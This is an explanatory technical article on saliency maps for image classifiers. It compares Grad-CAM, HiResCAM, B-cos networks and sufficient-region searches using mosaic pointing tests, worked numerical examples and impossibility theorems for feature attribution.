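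Ordinary training doesn't specifically encourage a classifier to use every dog in a photograph. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) compares a photograph to a bag of regions with one label for the whole bag. Training on the label "dog" rewards a high total score for that class, whichever regions it comes from. In some photographs, a few patches supply enough of the score. If one dog does, the others may add little, and a faithful saliency map will show them only faintly.

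The training task can change how many objects a map covers. Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network that writes captions, and in one photograph the map for the caption covered every kite and every person, although they were small. So Grad-CAM can show many objects at once. Perhaps a network is more likely to use all the kites when it writes a caption about several of them than when it assigns a single class label, but one photograph can't establish that.

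Zhang and colleagues' results show why one map can't easily both point to an object and cover all of it. Their contrastive method did best in the pointing game, but when they used it to draw boxes around the main object in ImageNet photographs, its error was 57.0%, compared with 38.7% without the contrast. They explain that the contrast usually leaves only the most discriminative part of an object, while the box test favors maps that cover the whole object.

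Newer methods related to CAM still have opposing aims. *Region-CAM* (2025) aims to cover whole objects, and it placed boxes on ImageNet photographs more accurately than three other methods at every threshold. CASE, by Williamson and colleagues, instead keeps what is specific to a class and removes what similar classes share. In a photograph of three terriers, CASE could darken a dog that raised the terrier score if most of the evidence from that dog also supported other breeds.

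A map can also miss a small dog because its grid is too coarse, a problem that SVD-Fusion CAM addresses. A dog that fills 5% of the picture occupies about two and a half cells of a 7 × 7 grid, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that a map needs about four to place its peak reliably. Their method keeps the main spatial patterns in the gradients and combines the last layer with a finer one. On VOC, adding the finer layer raised the pointing score by 21.4 percentage points for objects below 5% of the picture, but by only 1.0 for those above 35%. The method's overall pointing score of 94.72% was the highest of the ten compared, but its overlap with the boxes, at 26.10%, was far below that of Grad-CAM++. The pointing score depends on where the map peaks, so the gain doesn't show that the method finds a second dog.

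Domeniconi and colleagues also use several layers, in a method called RefineCAM. They multiply the maps from different depths, so a region stays bright only if it is bright in all of them. This removes noise and sharpens edges, but they acknowledge that it can't recover a region the original maps left out. It could also make a faint dog fainter. If the far dog is at 0.2 in two maps and the near dog is at 1 in both, multiplying the maps lowers the far dog to 0.04 and leaves the near dog at 1.

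*EXP-CAM* (2025) searches for small masks that preserve the classifier's prediction. For a photograph of several otters, it produced separate explanations, each concentrated on a different animal. If each mask preserves the prediction by itself, any one otter is enough for that prediction. A single heat map highlighting every otter can't show this, because it would look the same if the prediction depended on all of them together.

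## Mosaics in which only one picture can affect the score

When a photograph shows several dogs, nobody knows in advance how much each one raised the "dog" score, so there is no correct saliency map to compare with. A mosaic of separate photographs partly solves this problem. If one tile shows a cat and the others show a bus, a banana and an airliner, most of the evidence for "cat" should come from the cat's tile, so a "cat" map that is bright in other tiles is suspect.

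### The grid pointing game

The grid pointing game turns this idea into a score. Researchers arrange photographs of different classes in an $n \times n$ grid, give the whole grid to the classifier as one image, and compute a map for each class. The score for tile $i$ is the share of the map's positive values that fall on it:

$$L_i = \frac{T_i}{T_1 + T_2 + \cdots + T_{n^2}}$$

Here $T_i$ is the sum of the map's positive values on tile $i$. If the positive values of the "cat" map add up to 30 on the cat's tile, 6 on the bus, 3 on the banana and 1 on the airliner, the score is $30/40 = 0.75$. A map with all its positive values on the cat's tile would score 1, and one with them spread evenly over the four tiles would score 0.25, or 1/9 on a 3 × 3 grid.

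The whole tile counts as correct, so highlighting the sofa under the cat doesn't lower a map's score. The score uses every positive value in the map, whereas the older pointing game uses only the highest point. Negative values don't count, so marking the bus as strong evidence against "cat" wouldn't change the score.

The main weakness is that another tile may also raise the score. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a mosaic with two different kinds of dog in opposite corners. The network classifies each photograph correctly on its own, but in the mosaic the occlusion map for the first dog's class highlights both dogs. Occlusion measures actual changes in the score, so this is good evidence that the second dog contributed to the score.

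If the first dog adds 8 to the logit for its class, the second dog adds 4 and the other tiles add nothing, a faithful map scores $8/12 = 0.67$. A map that scored 1 would leave out the second dog's contribution, which is a third of the evidence.

Researchers try to avoid this by using only photographs that the network classifies with high confidence, but that helps less than one might expect. A probability of 99% for "boxer" means that the boxer logit is at least 4.6 higher than the terrier logit, since $\ln(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.6$. The terrier logit could still be high, and the boxer's fur could raise it.

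### Cutting the connections

Rao and colleagues removed the doubt by changing the network. Their test, DiFull (short for "fully disconnect"), passes each tile through the convolutional layers separately and then gives each tile its own copy of the classification layers. The output for the top-left tile depends only on that tile, so any brightness elsewhere on its map is an error.

A less strict version, DiPart, lets the convolutional layers process the whole mosaic but still classifies each tile separately. Only areas near the border can then affect a neighboring tile's output. The two versions gave very similar results.

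Cutting a connection is also stricter than covering a tile, because a blank patch can still influence a network through its shape and position, as Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*.

The 2022 experiments used VGG11 and ResNet18, both trained on ImageNet. Each network was tested on mosaics of photographs that it had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. For each method, the researchers made 2,000 maps of 2 × 2 mosaics in each of the three settings. In DiFull and DiPart, the bottom-right tile showed the same class as the top-left one. This helps identify methods that highlight anything resembling the class, whether or not it affected the output.

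Grad-CAM highlighted both copies. To see why, suppose each tile fills one cell of the last feature maps and a butterfly detector has values of 4, 0, 0 and 4. Only the first cell is connected to the output, so the gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to 0.25 and multiplies every cell by that average, which gives 1, 0, 0 and 1 and a score of 0.5. Multiplying each cell by its own gradient would give 4, 0, 0 and 0 and a score of 1.

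Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM made the same mistake because they also use a single weight for each feature map. LayerCAM weights each cell separately and did not make this mistake.

For ResNet18, though, the mistake occurs only because of the cut. An ordinary ResNet18 averages each feature map over all positions, so a butterfly detector affects the score equally at every position. Both butterflies would raise the score, and Grad-CAM would be right to show both. In a VGG network, the same error can occur without a cut.

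Gradient methods had near-perfect scores on DiFull because the gradient at a disconnected pixel is zero. Guided Backpropagation also passed, although its maps mostly redraw the photograph. On the ordinary mosaic, the same methods did badly when applied to the pixels. Their positive values were almost as likely to fall outside the correct tile as inside it, so the maps were close to noise. DiFull is therefore a minimum requirement. It catches definite errors, but a method that passes may still be useless.

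Among methods that cover parts of the image, occlusion did well on DiFull because covering a disconnected tile does not change the score. RISE did poorly in all settings. It covers many random areas at once and gives credit to the pixels left visible when the score is high, so a disconnected pixel can get credit just because it was visible at the same time as the correct tile. Using 1,000 random masks was not enough to remove this noise.

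### The same layer for every method

The comparison above is partly unfair because Grad-CAM usually starts from the last convolutional layer and explains only the short calculation that follows, while gradient methods usually start from the pixels and have to explain the entire network. Rao and colleagues therefore applied every method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer.

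Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage came from the layer at which people use it. At the last layer, gradient times input and integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM on the ordinary mosaic. At the input, Grad-CAM and most related methods had median scores below that of an even map.

For ResNet18, some of this agreement is mathematically necessary. Only averaging and one linear layer remain after the last feature maps, so gradient times input, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients with a zero baseline all give the same map up to a constant factor. VGG11 has several layers left at that point, so its results are more informative. For VGG11, the scores of all the methods had moderate to strong rank correlations with one another across mosaics.

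Rao and colleagues also sorted the maps from best to worst. In the worst few percent, gradient times input and Grad-CAM at the last layer often highlighted other tiles with features that fit the target class. The researchers say that the network may have used those features, but the ordinary mosaic can't show whether it did.

The later study found the same pattern in seven networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152. The exception was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which scored highly at every layer. LRP starts with the logit and divides it among the units of each layer below according to fixed rules. However, the main version passed back only positive contributions through the convolutional layers, which suits a score that counts only positive values. Results for other versions varied greatly with $\gamma$, a setting that controls how much extra weight positive contributions receive.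 LRP can also give different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a similar effect in the older pointing game. A popular software library counts a hit if any of the pixels tied for the maximum lies on the object. Methods that give whole patches a single value can have hundreds or thousands of tied pixels, which gives them many chances to hit. Picking one of those pixels at random removed most of the advantage of two such methods, LIME and KernelSHAP. Averaging every map over cells of 16 × 16 pixels brought the leading methods' scores closer together.

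### Smoothing a gradient map

A noisy gradient map can contain useful information that a grid score misses. Suppose the pixels in the cat's tile contribute +9 and −5 to the cat logit, and those in the bus's tile contribute +7 and −9. The score is the cat tile's share of the positive values, $9/16 = 0.56$. If neighboring pixels within each tile are added together first, the totals are +4 and −2, and the score is 1.

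Rao and colleagues got this effect by blurring the maps. On VGG11, blurring helped both integrated gradients and gradient times input. With the widest blur, integrated gradients at the input scored better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The two methods also began to succeed and fail on the same mosaics, and the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80 with a blur 129 pixels wide.

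On ResNet18, blurring improved integrated gradients but not gradient times input. The researchers suspected batch normalization, a step that shifts the values in each feature map so that they center on zero. The signs of an input and its contribution then depend on this shift, and some of the evidence moves into bias terms, which the map leaves out. When they tried a VGG11 with batch normalization, blurring no longer consistently improved gradient times input.

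The blurring that produces this improvement also removes detail. The widest blur was 257 pixels across, wider than the 224-pixel tiles. Such a map can show which tile mattered, but it can hardly separate a cat's ears from its paws. Blurring also spreads some brightness across the tile borders, which slightly lowered the DiFull scores.

### HiResCAM and its proof

Draelos and Carin had already traced Grad-CAM's error to the averaging of gradients. Their remedy, HiResCAM, multiplies each gradient by the detector's value in the same cell and only then adds up the feature maps:

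$$\mathrm{HiResCAM}^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

For example, a network could have one 2 × 2 feature map, followed by a single linear layer with no bias and a separate weight for each cell. If the weights are 3, −1, 0 and 2, their average is $(3 - 1 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1$, so Grad-CAM multiplies every cell by 1.

| Cell | Detector's value | Weight | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
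|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Top right | 4 | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 10 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

The logit is 8, the sum of the HiResCAM values. Grad-CAM makes the top-right cell as bright as the top-left one, although the top-right cell lowered the score. It also highlights the bottom-left cell, which had no effect.

The proof that HiResCAM is correct here takes two lines. If one linear layer follows the last feature maps, the logit is a weighted sum of their cells, and each gradient is simply the weight:

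$$S_c = \sum_{k,i,j} w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij} + b_c, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = w^{c,k}_{ij}$$

Substituting the weights into the HiResCAM formula and adding up the cells gives

$$\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{HiResCAM}^c_{ij} = \sum_{k,i,j} w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij} = S_c - b_c$$

So each cell's value is exactly what that cell added to the logit. In a network that averages its feature maps first, HiResCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM.

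The proof requires a single linear layer after the feature maps, so the guarantee does not hold for VGG-16, which has three layers there with ReLUs between them. HiResCAM is the same calculation as gradient times input, applied to the feature maps instead of the pixels, so it too can give zero credit to a detector whose effect has leveled off. The good last-layer results for gradient times input in the mosaic tests are therefore also results for HiResCAM.

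To compare HiResCAM with Grad-CAM, Draelos and Carin rebuilt a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 without the pooling step, so that the two methods' maps could differ. They measured the distance from each map to the locations the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, but this is uninformative because the proof makes HiResCAM the definition of the correct answer. Grad-CAM's distance was never zero, and on the ResNet it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes.

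Grad-CAM nevertheless matched the outlines of objects slightly better, with an average overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet. People who compared 250 pairs of maps also usually found Grad-CAM's more focused on the labeled object. Grad-CAM's averaging had spread the highlighted area beyond what the network used, and the extra area often covered more of the object. In chest scans, the same spreading made it look as if a network had identified lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

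### B-cos networks

HiResCAM is exact only down to the last feature maps. To get an exact map of the pixels, one can build a different kind of classifier. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace the ordinary weighted sum in each unit with

$$\mathrm{B\text{-}cos}(x; w) = \hat w^T x \,\cdot\, |\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}$$

where $\hat w$ is the weight vector scaled to length 1 and $B$ is a number above 1, usually 2. The cosine measures how closely the input's direction matches that of the weights. For an input of (3, 4), weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. Weights of (1, 0) would give an ordinary sum of 3, but the cosine is 0.6, so with $B = 2$ the output is only 1.8. A unit can therefore respond strongly only if its weights resemble the input, and training pushes the weights toward patterns that occur in the pictures.

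Once the input is known, each cosine is just a number, and each layer acts as an ordinary matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives a single matrix for that photograph:

$$S(x) = W_L \cdots W_2 W_1\, x = W(x)\,x$$

The map for a class multiplies each pixel by the corresponding entry in that class's row of $W(x)$, and its values add up exactly to the logit. The networks have no bias terms, because a bias would add to the logit without belonging to any pixel. They also store each color together with its opposite, such as red and 1 − red, so that black pixels have nonzero values and can contribute.

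A map can add up exactly to the network's output and still not be useful. The output of an ordinary ReLU network without biases also equals its gradient times its input, but the resulting map can look like noise. B-cos differs by pushing the weights to match the input.

*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tests many such networks on 3 × 3 mosaics, where a map spread evenly over the mosaic scores 11.1%. The table compares each B-cos network's own map with integrated gradients on the ordinary version of the network.

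| Network | ImageNet accuracy with B-cos | Change in accuracy (points) | Grid score, B-cos map | Grid score, integrated gradients on ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | −0.2 | 90.2% | 26.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.6% | −0.8 | 92.1% | 23.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 75.6% | −2.0 | 91.2% | 27.1% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5% | −5.0 | 69.6% | 23.1% |

Integrated gradients is a weak baseline in this test. Grad-CAM did much better, though still worse than the B-cos maps, and its maps are far coarser. Besides the loss of accuracy, the 2022 study reported that B-cos networks took up to 60% longer to train and run.

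The larger drawback is that a B-cos map explains only a B-cos network, so an existing classifier has to be replaced. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, reduced this problem by converting trained networks and then training them further. Conversion raised a ResNet-18's grid score from 21.4% to 87.6% and its accuracy from 69.6% to 71.5%. When they left the biases in, the grid score reached only 47.2%. On average, conversion matched a B-cos network trained from scratch in about a fifth of the training time. But it lowered the accuracy of a stronger ResNet-50 from 80.9% to 77.3%.

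A B-cos map also doesn't predict what would happen if someone removed a pixel. With the input (3, 4) and weights (0.6, 0.8), the two values contribute 1.8 and 3.2 to the output of 5. Setting the second value to zero reduces the output to $1.8 \times 0.6 = 1.08$, rather than 1.8, because the input now points in another direction and the cosine falls to 0.6. The map correctly divides up the calculation for the original image, but removing a pixel changes that calculation.

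Some B-cos networks also learned to draw positive evidence for every class from the edges of the image and to use the object only to lower the scores of the wrong classes. The maps showed this correctly, but people could learn little from the bright edges. Böhle and colleagues changed the training targets to encourage positive evidence from the object, and the maps then concentrated on the object.

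Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) extend the approach in *FaCT*. They note that a B-cos map shows where the evidence is but not what it is, and they add a layer that breaks the network's internal values into a small number of active concepts. The concepts' contributions add up to the logit, and each concept has its own exact pixel map. In one photograph of a school bus, a concept for the color yellow supplied 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies the B-cos design to image generators, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) applies it to networks that process graphs.

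### What a mosaic can't test

A grid score gives the same credit for highlighting any pixel in the correct tile. If a classifier recognized a cat by its ears, a map that highlighted only the carpet in the cat's tile would still score 1. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull has the same limit, since it identifies locations that cannot affect the class score but not the pixels within a tile that do.

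The network already classifies the photographs confidently, so the tests provide little evidence about hard or ambiguous pictures. *DAVE* (2026), which uses 2 × 2 mosaics, follows a common practice of dropping any map with no positive values. If a method produced 100 such maps out of 500 and averaged 0.9 on the rest, its score would be 0.9, but counting the dropped maps as zero would lower it to 0.72.

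A grid score also depends on how the classifier's last layer was trained. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) made two classifiers with identical predictions by adding the same vector to every class's weights. LRP's maps scored 65.7% for one and 11.9% for the other. They also found that training the last layer with binary cross-entropy instead of softmax cross-entropy made maps more specific to the class, even for B-cos maps.

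A method can do very well on mosaics and still give a doctor a map that hardly matches the finding on a chest X-ray. In one comparison in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025), a B-cos network's own map overlapped the marked findings by only 1.6%, against 15.6% for Grad-CAM on an ordinary network. A version designed to remove artifacts from the maps reached 4.6%. This low overlap doesn't prove that the B-cos maps were unfaithful, since thin, scattered maps overlap little with any box.

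Mosaics also differ from ordinary scenes, in which objects touch or overlap and share a background that may affect the score. DiFull's answer is certain because the method removes all influence between tiles, but in a real photograph that kind of influence may be what someone wants to know about.

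## Photographs in which a few patches are enough

Cutting a network's connections determines which tiles of a mosaic can affect a score. In an ordinary photograph, many parts can affect the score, and any one of them may be enough for the network to recognize the object. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a goldfinch in which a VGG network confidently predicts "goldfinch" from any of three different regions when the rest of the picture is hidden. A dog's face, its ears and a second dog might be interchangeable in the same way. This redundancy helps a classifier, because a fence that hides the ears may leave the face visible.

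Softmax alone can make each of two redundant objects look unimportant. Suppose a classifier has only the classes "dog" and "cat", and each of two dogs in a photograph increases the dog logit's lead over the cat logit by 5. With both dogs visible, the lead is 10 and the probability of "dog" is 99.995%. Covering either dog leaves a lead of 5 and a probability of 99.3%, while covering both reduces the probability to 50%. Someone who covered one dog at a time and looked only at the probability would conclude that neither mattered. The logits would show the drop of 5, but if an internal response has already reached its maximum, covering one dog may not change the logits either.

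### One map for two opposite rules

The smallest example has two objects. Let $a$ be 1 if the first object is in the picture and 0 if not, and define $b$ the same way for the second. One classifier has the score $f = a + b - ab$, which is 1 if at least one object is present, and another has $f = ab$, which is 1 only if both are. Both scores are 1 when both objects are present.

The gradients with respect to $a$ are $1-b$ and $b$, so with both objects present they are 0 and 1. The table also shows the effect of deleting one object, the effect of inserting one into an empty picture, and the Shapley value. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average change in the score when an object is added, taken over every possible order of adding the objects. The table includes two more classifiers for comparison, and every number applies to each object separately.

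| Rule | Score | Gradient | Drop after deleting one | Rise after inserting one alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | $a+b-ab$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed | $ab$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each adds half | $(a+b)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither matters | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the either-or rule, the first object to arrive raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing. Under the both-needed rule, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each object comes first in half of the orders, so the average is 0.5 in both cases. Integrated gradients, starting from an empty picture, gives the same answer, because the gradient falls from 1 to 0 along the path in one case and rises from 0 to 1 in the other:

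$$\int_0^1 (1-t)\,dt = \int_0^1 t\,dt = \frac{1}{2}$$

A map with two equally bright dogs therefore fits both rules, the same ambiguity as in the photograph of several otters. The gradient distinguishes these two rules, but neither it nor deleting one object at a time can distinguish redundant objects from irrelevant ones. Deletion and insertion together distinguish all four rules.

A saliency map may highlight only one of two dogs in a photograph, or only a face. If one dog is enough to produce the label, a map of that dog alone correctly shows something sufficient for the label. But it doesn't follow that the other dog couldn't also produce the label, or that covering the highlighted dog would change the prediction.

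### Searching for sufficient patches

Shitole and colleagues looked for all the small regions of a photograph that are each enough for a classifier to recognize the class. They divided each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and defined a minimal sufficient explanation as a set of patches that keeps at least 90% of the class's original probability and has no smaller subset that does. The 49 patches allow $2^{49}$ selections, about 560 trillion, which is too many to try them all.

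Their main method, beam search, starts from the patches that an ordinary saliency map ranks highest. The widest version begins with 15 candidate sets of one patch each. It extends each set in 15 ways by adding one highly ranked patch, runs the network on the new sets and keeps the 15 with the highest probabilities. It repeats these steps until the sets pass the 90% threshold.

The search found a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer, at most about a fifth of the picture, for 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Grad-CAM's ranking of the patches produced such a set for only about half. The remaining patches were blacked out in these tests. When Shitole and colleagues blurred them instead, the sets tended to be smaller, perhaps because black patches create false edges.

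In their widest search, Shitole and colleagues found an average of 1.87 sets per photograph when the sets could share no patches and 4.51 when they could share one, which they round to two and five. The 1.87 average doesn't fit their own breakdown, in which 79% of the photographs have only one non-overlapping set, 15% have two, 2% have three and 1% have four. These photographs contribute 1.19 to the average, so the other 3% would need more than 20 sets each to raise it to 1.87, which is incompatible with the small variance reported in the same paper. Even by this breakdown, at least 18% of the photographs have two or more entirely separate sets.

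Shitole and colleagues display the sets in a structured attention graph. At the top are up to three sufficient sets, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each set are versions with one patch removed, each labelled with the network's probability. Each lower level has one more patch removed, down to a probability of 40%. One graph shows why the network classified a seashore as a shopping cart. A fence by the water resembled a cart and gave a probability of 52%, and adding the fence's reflection raised it above 83%.

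Sixty engineering students in three groups took part in a test of the graphs. Each student answered ten questions. Each question showed two partly covered versions of a photograph and asked which one would get the higher score for the original class. Students with the graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers, compared with 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM maps and 5.4 for those with maps from I-GOS, which searches for a small influential mask. Guessing would average 5, so the heat maps barely helped with this task.

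The task favored the graphs, since they display actual scores for partly covered pictures. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the sets that overlapped with it. A group that had the graphs without this feature scored significantly lower, but still significantly higher than the groups with heat maps. The graphs took longer to read. In a later review of its work, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), the same team reports that simple heat maps often raised people's trust without improving their predictions of a network's output, and sometimes made the predictions worse.

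Networks differ in how they combine patches. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran the search on 5,000 photographs with 13 networks. They then removed patches from the sufficient sets and counted the subsets that kept at least half of the original probability. The average was 330 per photograph for VGG-19 and 297 for ResNet-50. It was much higher for two newer networks, at 5,360 for the convolutional ConvNeXt-T and 7,268 for the transformer Swin-T. The older networks thus come closer to requiring every patch in a set, with any one set being enough. The newer ones tend to lose confidence gradually as patches are removed.

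These averages are rough because the number of possible subsets doubles with each patch, so a few photographs with large sets can dominate. Two versions of ConvNeXt allow a cleaner comparison, since both had 9.31 sufficient sets per photograph, with about 6.5 patches per set. Switching from layer normalization to batch normalization cut the number of subsets from 3,090 to 673. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalization, which scales each feature map separately, lets a few very active feature maps dominate the prediction.

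### Pixels that people can't recognize

A sufficient region doesn't have to contain a face, an ear or anything else a person would recognize. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. For each image, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the predicted class's probability, until only 5% of the pixels (about 50) remained.

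A ResNet-20 classified 92.48% of these reduced images correctly, compared with 92.52% of full images. With a random 5% of the pixels instead, it did no better than chance. Four people who saw the selected pixels from 100 images were right 19.2% of the time.

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the remnants alone. These networks reached 92.49% accuracy on remnants of the test images, which suggests that the pixels contain real statistical patterns and that the first network was not merely overconfident. However, a trained network guided the selection with the rest of the image still available, so the arrangement of the surviving pixels could itself reveal the class.

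The sets were also specific to the network used to choose them. One ResNet-18 correctly classified 94.8% of the remnants chosen with it, but a second ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% of them. In the ResNet-20 remnants, pixels clustered along the bottom border because of how the program broke ties. When many pixels are interchangeable, an arbitrary rule can decide which ones appear in the explanation.

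In a faster version of the search, run on ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed about 9% of a photograph on average to reach 90% confidence. The sufficient pixels for "pizza" lay mostly on the plate's outline and the table, and those for "giant panda" included bamboo. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. Their search shows that a plate and a table can be enough for "pizza", but the pizza alone might also be enough, and we can't tell from one sufficient set whether the pizza or its surroundings mattered more in the full photograph.

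### Several explanations of one image

One way to compare interchangeable parts is by their responsibility for the label, which Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) use as the basis of a program called ReX in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. A part's responsibility is $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest group, including that part, whose members must all change to alter the label. Unlike the Shapley value, responsibility gives different values for the either-or and both-needed examples. Each object has a responsibility of 1/2 in the either-or example, because both must be removed to change the label, and 1 in the both-needed example, because removing one is enough.

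Computing it exactly is intractable for a real photograph, so ReX estimates it by dividing the picture into four parts, testing every combination of covered parts, and subdividing the parts that appear in successful combinations. By default, ReX repeats this 20 times from different random divisions.

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) uses the resulting map to find several explanations of one image. Its program, MULTEX, reveals only a circular area at a random position. If the classifier doesn't give the original label, MULTEX enlarges the circle, and after several failures it moves the circle toward pixels with more responsibility. Once the classifier gives the original label, MULTEX removes the pixels that aren't needed to keep it.

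For a photograph that ResNet-50 classified as "tennis racket", MULTEX found three separate regions. Two overlapped the racket, and each gave the label a probability of about 23%. The third, part of the player's shorts, gave it 25%. A map of the racket alone would have shown the two sufficient regions there but not the one on the shorts, which probably reflects a flaw in the classifier.

The number of explanations depends heavily on what counts as sufficient. MULTEX normally requires only that the original label rank first. By that standard, 92% of 3,923 ImageNet photographs had more than one non-overlapping explanation. When Chockler and colleagues also required 90% of the original probability, the share fell to 48%. The program for structured attention graphs found more than one for 30% of the same photographs.

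Chockler and colleagues object that the graphs' definition doesn't require the class to rank first. At the usual 90% threshold this makes little difference, since 94% of the graph program's sets on ImageNet produced the top class. Chockler and colleagues' own definition does require the class to rank first, but a class can do so with a very low probability. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) includes a photograph of a washbasin that ResNet-50 recognized with a probability of 60% from the whole image but only 4% from the smallest sufficient set.

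Kelly and Chockler also separate the pixels that are enough from those the label can't survive without. They call a set necessary if masking it changes the label, and complete if it is both sufficient and necessary. In each case they look for a set with nothing to spare. For the two objects, the definitions give these sets:

| Kind of set | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | First alone, or second alone | Both together |
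| Necessary | Both together | First alone, or second alone |
| Complete | Both together | Both together |

The sufficient sets under one rule are the necessary sets under the other, so having both kinds shows which rule applies. The complete set is the same under both rules, so a picture of it would be as ambiguous as the Shapley values.

Across three networks and three datasets, ReX's sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image on average. Exactly restoring the original probability required about 53% of the image. Most of the extra pixels affect the classifier's confidence without deciding the label.

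Revealing more of a photograph can even change the predicted label. A classifier predicted "ladybug" from one small part of a ladybug photograph, switched to "newt" when a few more pixels from the same photograph were added, and predicted "ladybug" again from the whole picture. A part that is enough in isolation may therefore not be enough alongside other pixels, and a search that assumes more of the picture always helps can go wrong.

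Other recent work confirms that sufficient regions depend on the network as well as the photograph. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared 15 networks and found that the average sufficient region ranged from 5% of the image for a large ConvNeXt to 25% for Inception-ResNet. For a photograph of a seashell, ResNet-152's region didn't overlap at all with another network's. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which lets pixels be partly visible, also found that a transformer and a ConvNeXt often needed different regions. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses sufficient and complete sets of pixels to build altered medical images.

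The size of a set is harder to interpret. Kelly and colleagues found larger sets for misclassified photographs, while Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified CIFAR-10 images. The two studies used different images, networks and definitions of "enough". Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that size may also reflect how well a network handles a mostly blank picture.

### What a complete and linear map can't settle

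In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a whole family of methods has a problem similar to the one in the two-object example. The family consists of methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and the model's average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model's output is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, each input gets the value it would get if its function were the whole model.

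An example with a single pixel shows why these properties cause trouble. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is 0. In one model, the output equals the brightness. In another, the output rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.6, then falls by 0.1 for each further 0.1 increase in brightness. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 0.8 at a brightness of 0.8, so any complete method gives the pixel a value of 0.8 in both models. But raising the brightness to 0.9 would raise the first output to 0.9 and lower the second to 0.7.

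The theorem generalizes this. Someone looks at an input's value on the map and chooses between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the image, for example that the output rises with the input or that it falls. Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of switching to the second when that one is true, each for the least favorable model. For any complete and linear method,

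$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip, which scores 0.5 on both, already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary around its present value, with at least part of the baseline outside the range in question. It also assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to follow either hypothesis near the image and bend elsewhere, as the second model does at 0.6. ReLU networks are flexible enough. The two-object example illustrates the same loss of information, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover it because its objects can only be present or absent.

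Under these assumptions, a complete and linear map is not enough on its own to establish whether brightening a region would raise or lower the score, or whether changing it would have any effect. Increasing a feature with a positive value may not raise the score, and the model may still use a feature whose value is zero. The result extends to groups of inputs, so it also applies to whole regions.

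The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on three image datasets by changing single pixels and comparing the results with what the maps implied. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing, but so did the plain gradient and two other local methods. The image experiments therefore don't show that complete and linear methods are worse than the others. On tables of data, such as credit applications, the local methods sometimes did much better.

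Despite the theorem, the plain gradient reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change to an input would matter. A map can also be reliable if the model is simple enough. CAM is exact for the last feature maps because only a linear calculation follows them.

The theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack at least one of the two properties, though that doesn't make them reliable. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* keeps linearity but rejects completeness as too restrictive. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for language models, has neither property, because it uses scores only to rank parts of the model against one another.

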